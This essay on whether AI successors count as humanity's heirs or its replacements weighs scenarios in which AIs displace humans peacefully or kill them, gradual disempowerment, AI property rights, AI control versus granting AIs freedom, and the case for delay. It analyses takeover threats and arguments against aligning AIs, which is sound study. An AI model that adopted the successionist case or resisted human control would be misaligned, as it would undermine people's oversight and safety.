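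The table shows what each of the three main views would count as lost, compared with a good human future, for four kinds of successor. The last row covers the hypothetical case where selection has made AIs behave as human descendants would.

| Successors | If only welfare matters | If value is fragile | If we may favour humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious AIs with happy, varied lives that we couldn't understand | Nothing, and there may be a gain | Little, if they still care about novelty, truth and one another | Humanity, unless people have come to regard the AIs as family |
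| Conscious AIs that replay one perfect experience | Nothing, if welfare is only happiness | Nearly everything | Humanity and almost all its projects |
| AIs that keep our laws, music and manners but feel nothing | Everything | Nearly everything | Humanity, though a few of its projects go on |
| AIs that act as human descendants would, but want only more descendants | Depends on what their lives feel like | Nearly everything, once competition stops rewarding the rest | Humanity, since acting like a relative doesn't make someone one |

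## How the two framings change judgements of particular transitions

Two hypothetical people, Clara and Ralph, agree about everything that happens in the six scenarios. Clara sees continuation because she thinks of the successors as humanity's heirs, while Ralph sees replacement because he thinks of them as newcomers who take our place. Their verdicts differ widely in some scenarios and are almost identical in others.

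Ralph and Clara will usually both accept scenario 1, in which nobody builds advanced AI and children succeed their parents. If Ralph cares about values as well as ancestry, he may worry about how those values will drift over thousands of years. Clara may feel some regret, as Hanson would, that humanity never had stranger descendants.

In scenario 2, Clara sees people continuing in a new form. Ralph's judgement depends on whether he thinks a software copy of a person is a person. If he does, he sees living among a majority of emulations as like growing old among a younger generation. If he doesn't, he sees the emulations as machines impersonating the dead.

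Clara compares Scenario 3 to parents who have retired while their children run the family firm. Ralph sees people who have lost their say in what happens to their own planet, even if they are safe and comfortable. They disagree about whether human control matters apart from human well-being.

Clara and Ralph disagree most about scenario 4. Clara may grieve for the last humans, much as we grieve for a grandmother who dies at 95 with her family around her. Ralph sees the extinction of his species, and it doesn't console him that everyone involved is considerate.

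Both condemn scenarios 5 and 6, because the AIs kill everyone. Clara can find some consolation in scenario 5, since the killers go on to live by values she recognises. In scenario 6, her only consolation is that the AIs descend from humanity. That is enough for some people. One AI researcher told Vox that the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text, and this reasoning would also apply to a paperclip maximizer trained on that text.

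| Scenario | Clara (continuation) | Ralph (replacement) | What drives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No advanced AI | Acceptable, perhaps a missed chance | Acceptable, unless values drift too far | Whether biological descent makes up for changed values |
| 2. Emulations outnumber biological people | Good | Good or terrible | Whether a copy of a person is a person |
| 3. AIs run the economy, humans are a secure minority | Good, like a retirement | A serious loss, though people can live with it | Whether it matters who is in charge |
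| 4. AIs run the economy, humans die out peacefully | Sad but acceptable | A catastrophe | Whether humans must exist for the future to go well |
| 5. AIs with human values kill the humans | An atrocity, with some consolation afterwards | An atrocity | Whether what follows is partly ours |
| 6. AIs with alien aims kill the humans | An atrocity | An atrocity | Almost nothing, unless bare descent counts |

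### Heirs who kill

In 1882 a teenager in New York State, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property but might have changed the will. The state's highest court ruled in 1889 that Palmer could not inherit, although nobody doubted that he was the grandson. Killing a man takes away his life and everything he hoped to do with it, even if the killer is his descendant. A daughter who throws her parents out of their house also wrongs them, even if she would have owned it one day.

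The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, compares AIs to children. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. But people don't usually object to murder because they think DNA is sacred. If an AI can enjoy its life and make plans, destroying it may also be wrong, even though its chips aren't sacred.

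Carlsmith presumes that Hanson, like nearly everyone, objects to AIs killing people or seizing their property, and that the disagreement is over how likely they are to do it. In his Quillette essay on mind children, Hanson says that developers monitor and test AI agents often and in detail, so a sudden turn to killing would be a radical change. Whether he is right depends on how well those tests work, and describing AIs as our children doesn't affect that.

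### Losing power without a fight

Scenarios 3 and 4 need to explain how humans could lose power without being attacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. If AI removes that need, they could serve people much less well.

Shops sell coffee, for example, because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. If AIs do the work, money stops going mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

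Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore its citizens more easily. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it. AIs could keep spreading such a belief after its human followers were gone.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early case of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

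People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster one that doesn't. Voters could demand laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on changing the laws and persuading voters. Warning signs could also mislead. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete, so anyone who watched only wages would think things were going well until quite late.

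Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the claim about states. Many rulers who live on oil revenue have little need of their subjects' consent and often don't seek it. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast one of the reasons for them. The test is only partial because Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, and no country has yet stopped needing its people entirely.

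*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That combination may be unstable, because people who have lost their jobs but can still vote could tax the machines, ban them or burn down the data centres.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions have in some ways gained from modern tools, but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford food, land or energy, even though the world is extremely wealthy.

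Clara and Ralph need to disagree only about relative disempowerment. Clara can call it retirement, and a commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* holds that losing power peacefully isn't necessarily bad. But she can't call absolute disempowerment retirement, because if children outbid their parents for food until the parents starve, the parents have a complaint even though nobody attacked them. Much therefore depends on whether humans would remain comfortable after becoming a minority.

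### Shareholders and foragers

Hanson hopes that older minds will retire on their property. In a blog post, *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan is optimistic about this arrangement in an economy of emulations. He says that robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders, and that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling the cars themselves. Hanson says only that biological humans could own most of such an economy "for a while".

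*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that, if AIs compete, humans would not stay in control by default even if they owned everything at the start. In a made-up example, humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%. Humans spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows 5% a year, while AIs reinvest theirs and their wealth grows 10%. After 100 years humans own just under half of all wealth, and after 200 years they own less than 1%.

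Over those 200 years, human wealth has also multiplied about 17,000 times. People are very rich if the things they need have become cheap, as medicine might, but if they need something in fixed supply, such as farmland, they have to bid for it with less than 1% of the world's money. So the same growth rates could lead to either kind of disempowerment, even if nobody steals anything.

Theft is a separate danger, and Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that we can reduce it by letting AIs own property too. AIs would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, and although robbing humans might be easy, every owner would fear being robbed next. The essay originally called this the best way to prevent a violent AI revolt. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi admitted that he had not argued for "best" and had removed the word.

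A reader of Carlsmith's essay, explaining Hanson's view, gives a reason to expect that AIs wouldn't unite against humans. Clever people could probably overpower everyone else if they joined forces, but they want different things and don't think of themselves as a group. If AIs are just as divided, some of them will have more in common with their human business partners than with other AIs.

This is a good argument as long as owners can't tell in advance whose property will be taken next. Settlers in North America respected one another's title deeds while taking land from Native Americans, and few settlers worried that the same thing would happen to them. Humans would also be easy to single out, because we need food and think slowly. We would be safer if breaking a promise to a human damaged an AI's reputation with other AIs.

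Hanson's own historical example is more hopeful. When a reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* suggested that dominant digital minds would exterminate us for our resources, he answered that farmers did not exterminate all foragers, and that industrial societies aren't exterminating traditional farmers. The reader called this "a very technical statement" and replied that until very recently farmers did exterminate foragers wherever they reached them, and that foragers survived mainly on land farmers had trouble reaching or had little use for.

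The reader overstates the point, since many foragers took up farming or married farmers. But the remaining foragers tend to live in deserts, dense forests and the far north. Humans would have a similar refuge only if AIs had little use for the places where we live. If they prefer to build in space, we might keep the Earth. If they want sunny land for solar panels, they would want land we already occupy. The first farmers were also the children of foragers, so foragers elsewhere lost their land to people who shared their ancestors.

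### Speed and control

Clara can see a thousand years of change compressed into 17 as the same change happening faster. Ralph points out that the people living through it have to hand over early. A shopkeeper who hands over to her daughter at 70 has had a career, while one who has to do it at 35 has lost most of hers, even if both daughters run the shop equally well. Clara should accept Ralph's point, because the younger shopkeeper's loss doesn't depend on who takes over.

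Fast change also leaves less time to learn. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and that AI could produce subtler versions of all of them at once. So thinking of AIs as heirs makes the outcome look better but does little to reduce the dangers of a fast transition.

The framing has more effect on how much control people think they may exercise over AI. Hanson observes in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that we teach our children when they are young and then let each generation change its culture, yet many people are horrified by the idea of giving digital minds the same freedom. Sutton asks whether you would want a button to turn off your child if the child did the wrong thing.

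Most parents would be appalled by the button, but they do decide when a four-year-old goes to bed, and they expect the police to stop a grown son who attacks people. Parents give up control gradually, as they see what sort of adult the child is becoming. An AI has no agreed age of majority, and it might become very powerful before anyone knows what sort of character it has.

One reader of Hanson's post imagines a digital mind that wants nothing except to clean houses for almost no pay. The reader thinks letting it do so wouldn't be slavery, and the mind might well deserve moral consideration, but the reader would not want every future mind to share its values. A Stone Age hunter who saw our world would find most of it incomprehensible but would still recognise families, love and beauty, while a world of clean, empty houses would give the hunter nothing to care about.

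Hanson replied that his test for slavery is whether digital minds are allowed to develop their own culture, not what they earn. He also asked why anyone who lets biological descendants have different values should be "more picky" about digital ones. The example of the cleaner suggests that we have never needed to be picky in that way because nobody's grandchildren will want only to clean houses. We can treat the cleaner well and still choose not to fill the universe with minds like it.

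Calling AIs children shifts the burden of proof. Clara expects anyone who wants to control an AI to justify it, as we would if someone wanted to lock up an adult, while Ralph expects a justification from anyone who wants to set it free. How strong a justification they require should depend on how much harm the AI could do and how well people understand it, and they could agree about both.

### Whether to wait

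In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson opposes a moratorium on AI research. In a later Quillette essay, he blames fear for holding back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and says computers progressed most because people feared them least. He has also argued that a committee that could stop AI worldwide until it was satisfied would tend to block it indefinitely, and that such power is frightening in itself. He would accept insurance against job losses and modest legal liability for the worst outcomes.

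His theory of cultural drift gives him another reason to hurry. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he says we probably won't build human-level AI or emulations before innovation stalls, even without a moratorium.

Some successionists go much further than Hanson. Vox reports that effective accelerationism, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Vox also says successionists consider it wrong to align AIs with human values, since AIs could become our moral superiors. But they could also become much worse than us, and alignment research is partly an attempt to find out whether they would turn out better or worse.

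In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit argues for waiting. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and might one day decide to hand over. That would be very different from a handover forced on us by competition. He complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good. Clara could agree with all of this and still think of AIs as her heirs, since many parents delay their children's inheritance.

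Ralph does not have to favour strict control either. *Consider granting AIs freedom* contrasts two policies for AI agents whose aims differ from ours. The first, which the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate, would keep such agents from getting enough autonomy to cause a catastrophe. The second would give them the autonomy they ask for, including the right to own themselves and make contracts. Ralph might prefer the second for the same reason countries sign treaties with their rivals.

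A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the case for delay depends on. Suppose the future is worth 100 if whoever inherits it has values we could live with, and 0 if not. Suppose also that human descendants have a 40% chance of ending up with ruinous values. A 30-year delay would allow researchers to lower the AIs' chance of ruinous values to 40% too, but there is a 5% chance that the delay never ends and the future is lost. The expected value of delay is then 0.95 × 60, or 57.

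If a is the chance that AIs built now end up with ruinous values, going ahead is worth 100 × (1 − a).

| Chance of ruinous values in AIs built now | Value of going ahead | Value of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as for humans | 60 | 57 |
| 43% | 57 | 57 |
| 70% | 30 | 57 |

If AIs are no more likely than humans to go wrong, as Hanson supposes, delay only adds the risk that it will never end. If that risk is 5%, delay is better only if the AIs' chance of going wrong is above 43%, three percentage points higher than the humans'. If the risk is 50%, delay is worth only 30, and going ahead is better unless the AIs' chance is above 70%. Delay is also worse if researchers learn nothing from it, as Hanson expects. The calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured, and Clara and Ralph both have reason to count them.

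The framing affects only what the outcomes are worth. Suppose Ralph values a future without humans at 50, however good the AIs' values are, and expects humans to die out if we go ahead now but not if we wait. If *a* is 40%, going ahead is worth 30 to him and 60 to Clara. He would delay and she wouldn't, although they agree about every probability.

### Explaining away the other side

Kulveit and Hanson each also have a theory about why people disagree with them. Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves distress. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they build it anyway. They want to see themselves as good people, and they don't like thinking about humanity becoming obsolete or extinct. An ideology that presents the disaster as a noble next step removes this discomfort and lets them see themselves as heroes.

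On this account, people assemble the ideology from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, and faith in progress. Kulveit lists "AIs as our children" among the ingredients and quotes Moravec and Sutton. He adds that AIs can now spread such ideas themselves, since a chatbot persona that convinces people it is conscious may win their protection.

He says he is explaining why the ideas might spread, whether or not they are true, though he also believes they are false and dangerous. His theory predicts that successionism appeals more to people who work close to advanced AI, which a survey could test. But even if the prediction came true, it wouldn't show that successionism is false, just as a frightened passenger who believes his plane is safe because he can't bear to think otherwise may still be right.

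One commenter objected that somebody could write a very similar post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Fear of AI also offers a heroic role to those who hold it. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideology of doom, and some notes for a post about it.

Hanson theorizes that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it with suspicion or hostility because it is different. In extracts from his essay that Arjun Panickssery (2023) posted, Hanson attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which ignorance about future AIs makes worse.

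Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's accusation in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more murderous, or to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore just favouritism towards our own group. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second step, which the two sides dispute, so Hanson has to establish that step before he can attribute the extra fear to favouritism.

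Carlsmith also thinks the diagnosis fits some of its targets badly. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that they are made of silicon. Some differences are also worth fearing. If you don't like murder and your neighbour Bob does, you can reasonably want to keep power away from Bob. Many people probably do recoil from AIs just because they are strange, but that doesn't show whether AIs are dangerous.

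Outside these circles, few people seem to find succession attractive. Vox's reporter expects the average person to find the views expressed at the "Worthy Successor" symposium repugnant. This is probably true, though polls have mostly asked about related subjects. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on a Yahoo and YouGov survey. But people can expect an outcome without wanting it, and "destroy" describes scenarios 5 and 6 much better than scenario 4.

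An experiment could measure the effect of the framing more directly. Researchers could give two groups the same description of scenario 4, except that one group would read about "our descendants" and the other about "the machines". If the groups gave very different verdicts, that would show that the label affected their judgement, but not which group had judged better.
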